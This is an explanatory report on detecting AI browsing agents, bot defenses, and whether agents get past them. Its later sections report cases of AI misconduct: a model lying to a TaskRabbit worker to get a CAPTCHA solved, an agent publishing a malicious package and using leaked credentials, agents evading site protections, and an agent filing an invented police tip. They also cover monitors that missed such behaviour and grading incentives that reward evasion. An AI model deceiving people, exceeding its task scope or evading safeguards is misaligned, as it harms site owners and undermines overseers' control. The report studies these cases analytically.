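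These scores are for identifying the particular agent or tool, which is harder than deciding whether a visitor is human. The 0.82 in *FP-Agent* mostly reflects confusion among Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome. Those mistakes would not matter to a site that wants to treat all agents alike.

However, the design of *FP-Agent* made people unusually easy to recognize. The local agents ran on the researchers' three computers and the students used their own, so the classifier never had to tell a person from an agent on the same machine. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share browser fingerprints in practice.

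*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* used the same two laptops for human visitors and local agents, so the classifier could not succeed just by learning to recognize a computer. This makes it better evidence that agents leave technical traces of their own. However, two laptops cannot represent the range of devices people use, and a classifier trained on only those two might mistake a person with a rare setup for an agent.

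In the study, IP address and encryption setup each identified hosted agents better than local ones. Combined, they identified hosted agents perfectly, but local agents were still confused with one another because they shared a network and had similar software. Agents' "stealth" modes often made them easier to detect.

### How far the results carry outside the laboratory

A real site cannot train its detector on every task that visitors might perform, so Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. Using behavior alone, its F1 score fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task was left out. With browser characteristics added, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents ran in the same few environments throughout, so the higher score probably overstates how well the method would work on a new site with unfamiliar visitors.

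Detection can also be too slow. In *FP-Agent*, the combined score stopped improving after about one minute and the behavioral score after about three. Most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a shop that waits for the best behavioral evidence may identify an agent only after it has paid. Kang and colleagues tested how soon a site could decide and got an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. That may be enough to justify a further check, but it is a poor basis for blocking a visitor.

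The agents also change. *FP-Agent* used fixed versions of its two open-source agents, but ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during the study, probably because OpenAI updated the agent. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the same agents, but they expect it to need regular retraining. Wang and colleagues found that the agents did not actively evade detection in their default form, so their results are a poor guide to how well websites can detect an agent whose operator is trying to hide it.

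The most important gap in the evidence is how often people are mistaken for agents. Kang and colleagues classified all 30 volunteers correctly, but with so few people, the true error rate could still be almost 10% by the usual 95% standard. *FP-Agent* tested its classifier on about 109 human runs. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on them, the true rate could be nearly 3%, or higher because each student contributed several similar runs. Undergraduates are also unlikely to represent older people or those who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader.

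### How commercial detectors performed

Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with two free Cloudflare tools for blocking AI bots. The tools fully blocked only Manus, while the other six agents completed every task. The comparison favors *FP-Agent*, which had trained on those same seven agents. Cloudflare probably recognized Manus, which is in its public directory of bots, because Manus identified itself. The result is better evidence of how much these free tools depend on bots identifying themselves than of how well Cloudflare's paid detection works.

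*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that most agents also got past two other widely used products. Of the 16 combinations of agent, model and settings tested, 14 passed Turnstile and 10 passed reCAPTCHA v3. Whether an agent passes reCAPTCHA v3 depends on the cut-off score that a site chooses, so a single detection rate means little without the cut-off and the share of people wrongly flagged as bots.

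Roundtable, which makes the detector Proof of Human, shows how much the scoring rules matter in *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*. It tested each of five detectors against 150 bot sessions, divided equally among scripted bots, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, with Roundtable's own product first, reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha next, and Turnstile in the bottom two. These rates combine all three types of bot, so they don't show how well each detector caught AI agents.

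hCaptcha did well there partly because Roundtable counted a session as caught whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle, unless an AI agent solved it. Many agents declined to try, and Roundtable did not encourage them to. It acknowledges that most could easily solve the puzzles when they did try, so it treats hCaptcha's score as an upper limit. It also acknowledges that it did not test the detectors on people and that outsiders would find the results hard to reproduce.

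*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a November test by Resemble AI, another company selling a detector. The range in the title is for six existing tools, while Resemble AI's own product caught at least 98.8%. This is weaker evidence because the company gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for human visitors. Without that error rate, the 98.8% figure is impossible to interpret, since a detector that flags everyone would catch 100% of agents.

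The incumbents dispute this. hCaptcha (2026) maintains that its puzzles remain highly effective against bots and agents, partly because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. That could be true even if most agents that attempt a puzzle solve it, because benchmarks leave out attackers who give up before trying, and the agents they test don't have to limit their spending.

Many sites would let an agent in no matter how good the available detectors are. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent 10 automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites. Nearly two-thirds of the sites stopped none of them, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026).

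### Watching the whole session

Cloudflare began offering Precursor, its system for monitoring entire sessions, to customers on July 13, 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Precursor adds a script to a customer's web pages that records pointer movement, typing rhythm and whether the page is visible. It updates the visitor's bot score throughout the session.

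In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters argue that automation can look human in short bursts but that this is hard to sustain. *FP-Agent* gives their argument some support, since its scores improved as it observed more of each session. Lee and Elmore report 206 million Precursor evaluations across 73,438 domains in one day, and say that suspicious behavior often begins partway through a visit. These figures show that Cloudflare can collect the data on a large scale, but not how often its conclusions are right. For most of those sites, Cloudflare has no independent record of whether a visitor was a person or a program.

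More observation might spare people some puzzles, but it reduces their privacy, because the movements that distinguish people from agents can also distinguish one person from another. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users by Crichton and colleagues, who found that a person's browsing behavior removed 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. Elmore and Wolters say that Precursor records the timing of keystrokes but not which keys people press, and that Cloudflare doesn't link the signals to accounts or lasting profiles. Visitors have to trust Cloudflare to keep to these limits.

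### How many of the visitors stopped are people?

Even an accurate detector can stop many people if agents are rare. Suppose a site receives a million visits, 5% of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people. It would flag 45,000 visits by agents and 19,000 by people.

- Agents make 50,000 visits, and the detector catches 45,000 of them.
- People make 950,000 visits, and the detector flags 19,000 of them.

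The site therefore stops 64,000 visits, and 19,000 of these, or about 30%, are by people. In general, if agents make a share *a* of visits, and the detector catches a share *d* of agents and wrongly flags a share *f* of people, then the proportion of people among those stopped is

*f*(1 − *a*) / [*f*(1 − *a*) + *da*].

A 5% share makes the detector look more reliable than a lower share would. Packer's November 2026 estimate, described earlier, was about one agent in 300 visitors once other bots were excluded. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

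| Agents' share of visits | 2% of people flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 69% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 300 | 87% | 25% | 3% |

If one in 300 visits came from an agent, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of people would stop almost seven people for every agent. Reducing false positives would help more than catching more agents. In the original example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would reduce people's share of those stopped only from 30% to 28%, while halving the false-positive rate would reduce it to 17%.

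False-positive rates may be much lower than 2% in practice. AIMultiple reports that DataDome publishes a rate below 0.01%, meaning that fewer than one person in 10,000 sees a challenge. If accurate, a rate that low would almost eliminate the problem. But confirming it would take a test on about 30,000 people with no false positives, and that is hundreds of times as many people as in any of the laboratory studies. DataDome may have enough traffic for such a test, but it would also need to know which visitors were people. If it relied on flagged visitors to complain or solve a puzzle, it would miss the people it had wrongly flagged who left without doing either.

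The agents' share is uncertain for a similar reason. As Fortune (2026) points out, detection systems count only the automated traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern. If many local agents go unnoticed, their true share is higher than one in 300, and the detector's success rate is lower than its owner believes.

A false-positive rate of 2% could also mean that the same 2% of people are mistaken for bots on every visit, because the habits that trigger the error, such as navigating by keyboard, probably don't change between visits.

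The harm from flagging visitors depends on what the site does next. If it shows an image CAPTCHA that takes 10.3 seconds, the average in the Irvine study, the 19,000 people in the example lose about 54 hours in total. If it blocks them, and 2% would have bought something with a $10 margin, it loses 380 sales and $3,800 in margin. The site could lose more by blocking the 45,000 agent visits, even though the detector identified them correctly. If those agents were shopping for customers who buy at the same 2% rate, the site would lose another 900 sales and $9,000 in margin.

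### Automation and abuse

Sites lose those sales by treating automation as abuse. A visit is automated if software carries it out, whether or not it harms the site or other people. All three laboratory studies measured only automation. *FP-Agent* explicitly detects agents regardless of intent, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* notes that some site owners may want to admit an agent booking a train ticket while keeping other bots out.

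If one in ten agent visits in the example is abusive, there are 5,000 abusive visits. A detector that catches abusive agents as often as harmless ones stops 4,500 of them, only 7% of the 64,000 visits it stops in total. The result could be much worse, because people who run abusive agents have the most reason to hide them. In the extreme case, the 5,000 agent visits the detector misses are all the abusive ones, so it stops no abuse even though it catches 90% of agent visits.

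Even a perfect detector of automation would miss some abuse carried out by people. It would correctly classify a worker at a CAPTCHA farm as human, but it would not detect that a spammer was buying the worker's answers to open fake accounts.

Automation is still useful evidence of abuse, since opening 10,000 accounts by hand takes far longer than with software. But the number of accounts is usually better evidence than how a single visitor moves the pointer. A ticket seller could limit how many seats each payment card can buy, whether a person or an agent places the order. Honest fans could then use agents without having to disguise them as people, although scalpers could get around the limit by using more cards.

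Lee and Elmore make a related distinction between risk, the likelihood that a particular action will do harm, and trust, which a visitor builds over time through reputation. They want sites to judge behavior instead of sorting visitors into good humans and bad bots, and describe a planned Cloudflare feature that would queue useful agents when a site is busy instead of blocking them. Their framework also rewards bots that identify themselves, which suits Cloudflare because it maintains a directory of such bots. An agent's reputation mostly reflects its operator's conduct, so it is a poor guide to what a particular user intends.

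## How do the defenses change the way agents are deployed?

Many agents get past commercial detectors, but a company that sells an agent to the public can hardly base its product on avoiding detection. When a site blocks an agent, its operator can respond openly in several ways. Nobody appears to have measured the drawbacks of each, so the table infers them from companies' documentation.

| Response | Who does the extra work | Who pays |
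|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | Operator signs requests, site adjusts its settings | Both, in staff time |
| Hand the step to the user | User | User, in time |
| Use an official interface | Merchant's platform builds it, operator connects to it | Both, in development costs |
| Sign an access agreement | Negotiators on both sides | Mainly the operator, in fees or concessions |
| Run on the user's device | User keeps the device on and supervises | User, who also takes on security risks |
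| Leave the site out | User finds another site or does the task by hand | User, and the site if it loses a sale |

### Identifying the agent

OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT Agent, which the laboratory studies tested, with a hosted browser in its ChatGPT Work product, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The new agent also signs its requests, but site owners may still have to let it in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives separate instructions for each security service. Owners who use Akamai have to create a bot category, add ChatGPT to it and set it to "allow", while those who use Cloudflare have to write a firewall rule. Only sites hosted by Vercel need no setup. The setup is a small job, but owners may have to repeat it for every operator they want to admit.

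A signature shows who runs an agent but doesn't entitle the agent to access a site. Lee reports in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare's own remote browser signs its requests and still always gets a bot score of 1, the lowest possible. Identification can even make an agent easier to block, as probably happened to Manus when Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free tools.

Some sites do give operators a reason to sign their agents' requests. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, applies its strictest rate limits to unsigned bots and agents. According to Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth*, signed bots and agents qualify for higher limits, and operators can apply if they need more. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require an agent to give its name in every request, answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer, and stay away if Amazon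 asks it to. Amazon has announced similar rules for the agents its sellers use.

### Official interfaces and local browsers

An official interface lets an agent search a catalog and fill a cart without using the pages built for people, so the site has no cursor movements to score and the agent usually has no puzzle to solve. Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent* describes an interface that any developer can connect to without an access key. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to choose a connected app over the browser when the app can do the task. Blocking is probably only part of the reason for using these interfaces, since an agent that reads structured data also avoids the expense of interpreting screenshots.

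If no interface exists, the agent can run in the user's own browser. Google's Gemini Spark can use either this local browser or a remote one. In the local browser, it can reach every site where the user is already logged in, but the user has to keep the device awake. If the device goes to sleep, Spark may continue in a remote browser, where the task stops at any log-in page until the user takes over, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

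The local browser is convenient because it has access to the user's accounts, but that access makes mistakes more serious. Google warns that malicious instructions hidden in a web page could trick the agent into revealing private information, and that the agent might buy something without permission. Running locally also does not give an agent the right to enter a site that has refused it. Amazon's rules cover any software that acts for a person, wherever it runs.

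Some sites will remain closed to agents. OpenAI tells users whose agent cannot enter a site to try another site or open the page themselves. In a November 2026 paper, Cloudflare argued that refusing agents will stop working once agents account for most traffic, because sites would be turning away most of their customers. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no date for this and no figure for current agent traffic. If agents are about one in 300 visitors, as Packer estimated, most sites can still refuse them without losing many visitors.

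### What agents do at log-ins, payments and CAPTCHAs

The main products differ in how much they leave to the user.

| Product | Log-in | Payment | CAPTCHA or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | User types the password into a secure form | User confirms, and may have to complete it | User may have to take over or go elsewhere |
| Gemini in Chrome | Can use saved passwords with the user's permission | User confirms or completes it | No specific rule |
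| Claude in Chrome | Uses existing log-ins | Prohibited | No bypassing of bot checks |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also bars Claude from creating accounts, whatever permissions the user has given. Anthropic says that when programmers use the extension with Claude Code, its coding tool, Claude pauses at a log-in page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to deal with it. Google's agent may hand control to the user when a site requires them to open an account or accept its terms of service.

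Anti-automation defenses explain only some of these pauses. They directly cause the interruptions at CAPTCHAs. But OpenAI also asks for confirmation before any action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial or legal commitment. On banking sites, the agent in its Atlas browser pauses to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. OpenAI would have reason to take both precautions even if no site blocked agents.

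OpenAI's cloud browser could not log in to websites when it launched. The company added that ability in August 2026, and a reviewer tried it a day later for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. The reviewer had to take over and solve several CAPTCHAs to reach Apple's dashboard for affiliate links, and the agent then collected and analyzed the data. Security measures on some other sites prevented the reviewer from logging in. This is one person's experience of a new feature, and some of the problems, such as a frozen screen, were evidently OpenAI's own.

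The reviewer stayed logged in afterwards, so a user may have to solve a CAPTCHA only once per session instead of once per task. This saves the user time, but the answer then shows the site only that a person was present at log-in, while software may do everything that follows.

### Merchants that require a person's approval

Some merchants require human approval regardless of what the agent's operator has decided. In July 2025, Shopify added a line to its shops' robots.txt files forbidding "buy-for-me" agents and any process that completes a payment "without a final review step", according to Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025). Shopify's policy for bots stated that "checkouts are for humans". Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* noted that such rules in a site's code are not legally binding.

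Shopify has since let agents complete some orders, but only with the buyer's approval. In May 2026 its shops began to publish a file of instructions for agents, which by default says that checkout requires explicit human approval, according to No7 Software's *Shopify Quietly Auto-Shipped /llms.txt, /agents.md and /.well-known/ucp* (2026). Under Shopify's current rules for its main interface, a buyer signed in with a Shop account confirms the total and chooses a payment method, and the agent then completes the order. These buyers can approve a purchase without visiting the shop, but others have to pay on the merchant's page.

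eBay's rule is stricter than it may appear. Since February 20, 2026, its user agreement has named "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" among its prohibited forms of automation. But the old and new wording in Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* shows that these are only examples. The clause covers all automated access without eBay's permission, so an agent whose user reviews every order still needs permission. Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, reports that eBay wanted to preserve the buying experience for people and to stop uncontrolled bots from undermining its revenue.

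Target requires customers to review an agent's purchases after they are made. Its terms from March 2026 treat anything a customer's shopping agent buys as "transactions authorized by you", according to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, and the customer must check what the agent did and promptly report anything unauthorized. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, recorded the same duty in August. Cloudflare argues that websites bear the cost when customers dispute an agent's purchases, and Target is trying to shift that cost to the customer. Google, as the agent's operator, similarly makes users responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases, according to its help page.

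### Blocked sites in tests of agents

Researchers who test agents on live websites meet the same barriers, and their results depend on how they count blocked tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) used two common sets of tasks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The researchers removed 43 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because one site blocked their network. They also removed nine sites from Online-Mind2Web, which accounted for 20 of its 300 tasks, because at least half of the attempts on each site had ended at a CAPTCHA, a refusal or a similar barrier. These exclusions removed just under 7% of the tasks in each set, and the researchers state that their scores are not comparable with scores on the full sets.

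After the researchers removed 48 impossible tasks from WebVoyager, 595 remained. Of these, 43 were on the site that blocked them, leaving 552. An agent that completes 442 tasks would score 80% if the blocked tasks are excluded and 74% if they count as failures. The higher score better measures the agent's ability, while the lower one is closer to what a user on that network would experience.

There is no agreed way to score tasks that CAPTCHAs block. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that the teams behind two agents, Wilbur and Agent-E, counted CAPTCHAs as failures, while other teams did not report them. Agent-E scored 73.2% on all 643 tasks. OpenAI reported 87% for Operator after removing an unknown number of tasks, so the two scores are weak evidence of which agent was better. Repeating a test may not settle the question either, because Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary show CAPTCHAs only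 some of the time.

Blocking explains a large share of the failures in some tests. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, examined 26 failures by the strongest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found anti-bot barriers in eight. One run could have several problems, so some of those eight may have failed anyway. In *BrowserArena* (2025), people's comments on the agents' steps revealed three prominent causes of failure, including CAPTCHAs.

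*WebFovea* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown of agent failures. Its agent answered about 55 of 100 public tasks correctly in at least one run. Sixteen tasks failed because the researchers' network could not reach the site, and another six failed because of obstacles such as image CAPTCHAs and pages that the agent could not operate. In 13 more, the answer key was out of date or used a different definition. Only about seven failures came from the agent's own limitations or bad decisions. A better model would therefore have improved the score much less than access to every site would have. In some of the 16 tasks, however, the site may have been unreachable for reasons other than bot defenses.

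These results make it risky to use a benchmark score to estimate how much work agents can take over. Leaving out blocked sites also changes the kind of work a benchmark covers. In *ClawBench*, the barriers stopped tasks on sites that people use to buy groceries (Instacart) and to find homes (Zillow), jobs (Indeed and ZipRecruiter) and rental cars (Sixt). A benchmark without such sites would overrepresent tasks that only require looking something up.

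Occasional blocks also add up when a job involves several sites. If an agent can get into 93% of sites, a rough estimate from the Online-Mind2Web figures, and blocks are independent, it will reach every site in a five-site job only about 70% of the time. That figure could change suddenly if one large security service altered its default settings, even with no change in the agent's abilities.

### The work left for people

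No study appears to have measured how much time users spend on approvals and handovers, but that time matters more for short tasks. Suppose a user spends a minute describing a task to an agent, 30 seconds logging in, 10 seconds on a CAPTCHA and a minute checking the result, for a total of 2 minutes 40 seconds. The agent saves the user 7 minutes 20 seconds on a booking that takes ten minutes by hand, but only 20 seconds on one that takes three.

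The user also has to be available. An agent that stops at a CAPTCHA while its user is in a meeting may lose the concert tickets it was trying to buy, even if the puzzle would have taken little time to solve.

By the same figures, one person could handle about 22 of the ten-minute bookings an hour instead of six, so an employer would need about 73% fewer staff hours for the same number of bookings. Requiring a human approver therefore keeps a person involved but does not preserve most of the work. The remaining staff would spend their time logging in, solving puzzles and checking what software has done.

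Operators can reduce the number of approvals they themselves require. Claude in Chrome has a mode in which the model checks each action for safety and usually continues without asking. Anthropic has made this mode the default in its newer side panel, though it uses more of the customer's allowance than manual approval does. Using more of the allowance does not remove a merchant's approval rule or a site's CAPTCHA, because the operator does not control those.

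### Who can negotiate

An AI company with enough customers may be able to get websites to relax their rules for its agents. eMarketer's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumed that eBay's ban on agents would not apply to ChatGPT, because eBay had worked with OpenAI on a trial of the Operator agent. Amazon was exploring partnerships in December 2025 while it blocked outside shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Google helped write a standard for agents' purchases, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with companies including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, according to its post *The new era of browsing*.

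Negotiation favors large operators partly because its cost is mostly fixed. If an agreement takes $50,000 of legal and technical work, it costs 5 cents per user for an operator with a million users and $50 per user for one with a thousand. No public data show how often sites turn down small operators, so their disadvantage is inferred from these costs and from the agreements larger companies have announced.

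Small operators can still get some access. They can rent a remote browser from a company such as Browserbase, which in August 2025 was in the first group of agents and browser services that Cloudflare recognized as signed. They can also use Shopify's main interface, which lets even a new developer's agent complete a purchase if the buyer signs in with Shop. Developers who want to identify buyers only through their own accounts have to use the Universal Commerce Protocol directly and get Shopify's permission to complete checkouts. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* reserves direct checkout for "trusted agents", and other agents have to send buyers to the merchant's site to pay.

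## Will AI agents try to get past the defenses?

When a site blocks an agent, the agent may stop or look for another way in, depending on whether the model is able to get past the barrier, whether it tends to try when a task seems to require it, and whether its operator or user wants it to. Evidence about one of these factors is often weak evidence about the others. For example, a benchmark in which a model solves CAPTCHAs shows only that the model is able to, because the testers asked it to solve them.

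### The GPT-4 test of 2023

The best-known early case comes from safety tests OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was testing whether the model could gather resources and act without help. In one test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

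The testers set the task, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, which had no tool for using web pages. People often say, wrongly, that the model hired someone on its own initiative. The excuse, though, was apparently the model's own idea. The episode is therefore some evidence that the model would mislead a person to complete a task, but it is not evidence that the model could have planned or carried out the whole scheme alone.

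### The Anthropic incident

Three years later, a model encountered a CAPTCHA without human help. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

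The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. To do that it needed an account, and the site required a CAPTCHA. The transcript is 1,022 pages long, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026). TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), mentions one stretch of 96 pages on CAPTCHAs, another of 26 and what appears to be a third of about 150. Together they make up roughly 27% of the transcript.

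Dellinger (2026) reports in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* that Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read the transcript, put the share at "like 95%". That is almost certainly too high, because the model also spent a long time looking for an email address and a phone number, and it continued its attack after publishing the package. Fraser also noticed that the model once spent half an hour solving CAPTCHAs to get an email address it already had.

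The model eventually published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The CAPTCHA delayed the attack, but PyPI's later check on the package did more to limit the damage.

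The incident also shows a weakness in defenses that rely on making access expensive, which deter only those who compare the expense with the expected gain. If each page held about 600 tokens, writing 270 pages at Claude Opus 5.5's list price would cost about $3, not counting the text the model had to reread. CAPTCHA farms charged at most 0.4 cents per solution in 2023. A spammer would have given up long before spending $3 on an account, but the model continued even after it wrote that it was "burning a lot of time" on the puzzles.

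### Why other agents pass more easily

In the benchmarks described earlier, most agents got past Turnstile and many got past reCAPTCHA v3. A United Nations University article reports that AI vision models can pass common image CAPTCHAs in two or three seconds. These results don't contradict Mythos 5's difficulties, because the conditions were different.

Browsing agents in benchmarks start with software for viewing and clicking on pages. Mythos 5 had trouble seeing the images at all, interpreting them, and clicking on its choices, and some puzzles expired before it finished. In one puzzle, it had to find a shape that didn't match the others, which is a different task from recognizing buses in photographs.

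A site may also reject a visitor who gives the right answer. *CAPTCHAs Still Catch AI Agents* describes research by Roundtable, which found that agents can often solve the puzzles but that their behavior over the whole session reveals that they are agents. Games don't include this check on behavior. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA-themed game, but says it is "hard to know what to believe right now". Even if the reports are accurate, they concern a different model and show only that it can solve the game's puzzles.

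Persistence also matters, because an agent that passes only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 independent attempts. The same agent would look like a near-total failure on a benchmark that allows one attempt. A low pass rate is therefore useful to a site mainly if the site also limits the number of attempts.

### Why the model kept trying

The CAPTCHA could also have stopped Mythos 5 by showing it that the site was real. When the model saw PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would be wrong, but then decided it was probably in a simulation.

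At first Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model act as its developers intend). By September the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing and that its behavior was reckless.

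The change followed several experiments. Anthropic showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, the same as without those signs. The model abandoned its original route every time only when it was told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

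Reminders of the rules worked only briefly. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

If browsing agents behave similarly, a site's refusal on its first page may have little effect by the time the agent reaches the checkout. The comparison is loose because this reminder came from the user, whose instructions usually carry more weight with a model than text on a web page.

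In a separate incident, an unreleased research model attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed that run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of the target's disappearance. Models that seem determined to get past a barrier may therefore sometimes persist because they have no acceptable way to stop.

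Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. The models also ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's products. These are good reasons not to expect shopping agents to publish malicious software, but they are less reassuring about minor breaches of a site's rules.

### Restrictions during ordinary tasks

Minor breaches have already happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. In one case, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Claude queried a state agency's database without paying. In another, it sent an invented tip to a police department through an online form. Anthropic described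 the real-world impact as minimal.

OpenAI's agents have done similar things on a larger scale. Between April and June 2026, they queried the statistics portal of the UN's trade and development agency more than 16,000 times. Loupia (2026), in *Des agents d'OpenAI ont tenté de contourner les protections d'un site*, reports that the agents got around the site's protections after being blocked, using means its managers had not authorized. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security found the agents had taken data from 55 organizations' sites. Most of the data was public.

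*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, from the research lab Transluce, provides the clearest link between this behavior and the agents' task. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on one day in June, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. The data the agents wanted matched a question about school counselors and harassment in four states from a public test of web research. The researchers infer that the agents were graded on finding the answer and that nobody had asked them to hack anything. Across the government sites in the study, agents sometimes broke explicit usage policies, but the researchers found no case of agents obtaining nonpublic information. The researchers could not confidently attribute all of the activity to OpenAI.

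OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had used several government sites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it was reviewing agents' internet use "during training and evaluation". So these agents were probably not working for customers, and OpenAI treats their conduct as misbehavior.

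None of these reports measures how often agents evade a barrier. The 200,000 requests may come from many attempts at a single question, so they are not 200,000 decisions to break a rule. As Rijo points out, Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of cases nor the share of runs in which they occurred. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of that severity, but most of those transcripts probably never involved a website that refused access. Nobody appears to have published the useful figure, which is the share of refusals that agents tried to get around.

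### What the laboratories forbid and test

Product rules, such as Claude in Chrome's ban on bypassing bot checks, show what an operator wants, but an agent may not always follow them.

The closest public tests examine whether a model stays within the limits of its task, not whether it accepts being blocked by a website. After the incidents, Anthropic built exercises that a model could complete only by going outside the stated scope or breaking out of its test environment. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do so on a real site.

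Anthropic's earlier tests had not predicted the incident. The company had never given a model a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. A browsing agent faces a comparable situation when its user wants something that is only available from a site that refuses agents. A test of this situation would need tasks where the correct result is to report failure. The benchmarks described earlier either count blocked tasks as failures or leave them out.

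Operators can also stop an agent while it is working. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in the September incidents. Other monitors, which reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. In October the company switched off live web access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring tools were reliable.

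### When evasion pays

The arguments about what agents will do in future are mostly about incentives, and an inequality makes them easier to compare. Let *G* be the gain from getting past a barrier, *p* the chance that an attempt works, *q* the chance of a penalty and *L* its size. Let *S* be the value of stopping and doing something permitted instead, such as asking the user for help. Evasion pays if

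*pG* − *qL* > *S*.

In training, an agent can earn a better grade by getting past a defense. Suppose it gets 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for reporting that a site refused access. If there is no penalty for evasion, any attempt with some chance of success is worth making. If the grader gives 0.3 points for an honest report of the refusal, an attempt is worth making only if it works more than 30% of the time. If the grader also deducts a point for evasion and detects it one time in five, the attempt has to work more than half the time.

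The Department of Education case fits this argument, since the agents apparently earned their grade by finding the answer. Anthropic's results support it less. The company found some biased reasoning during training, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is evidence that training can also teach restraint, though biased reasoning is only one possible cause of evasion.

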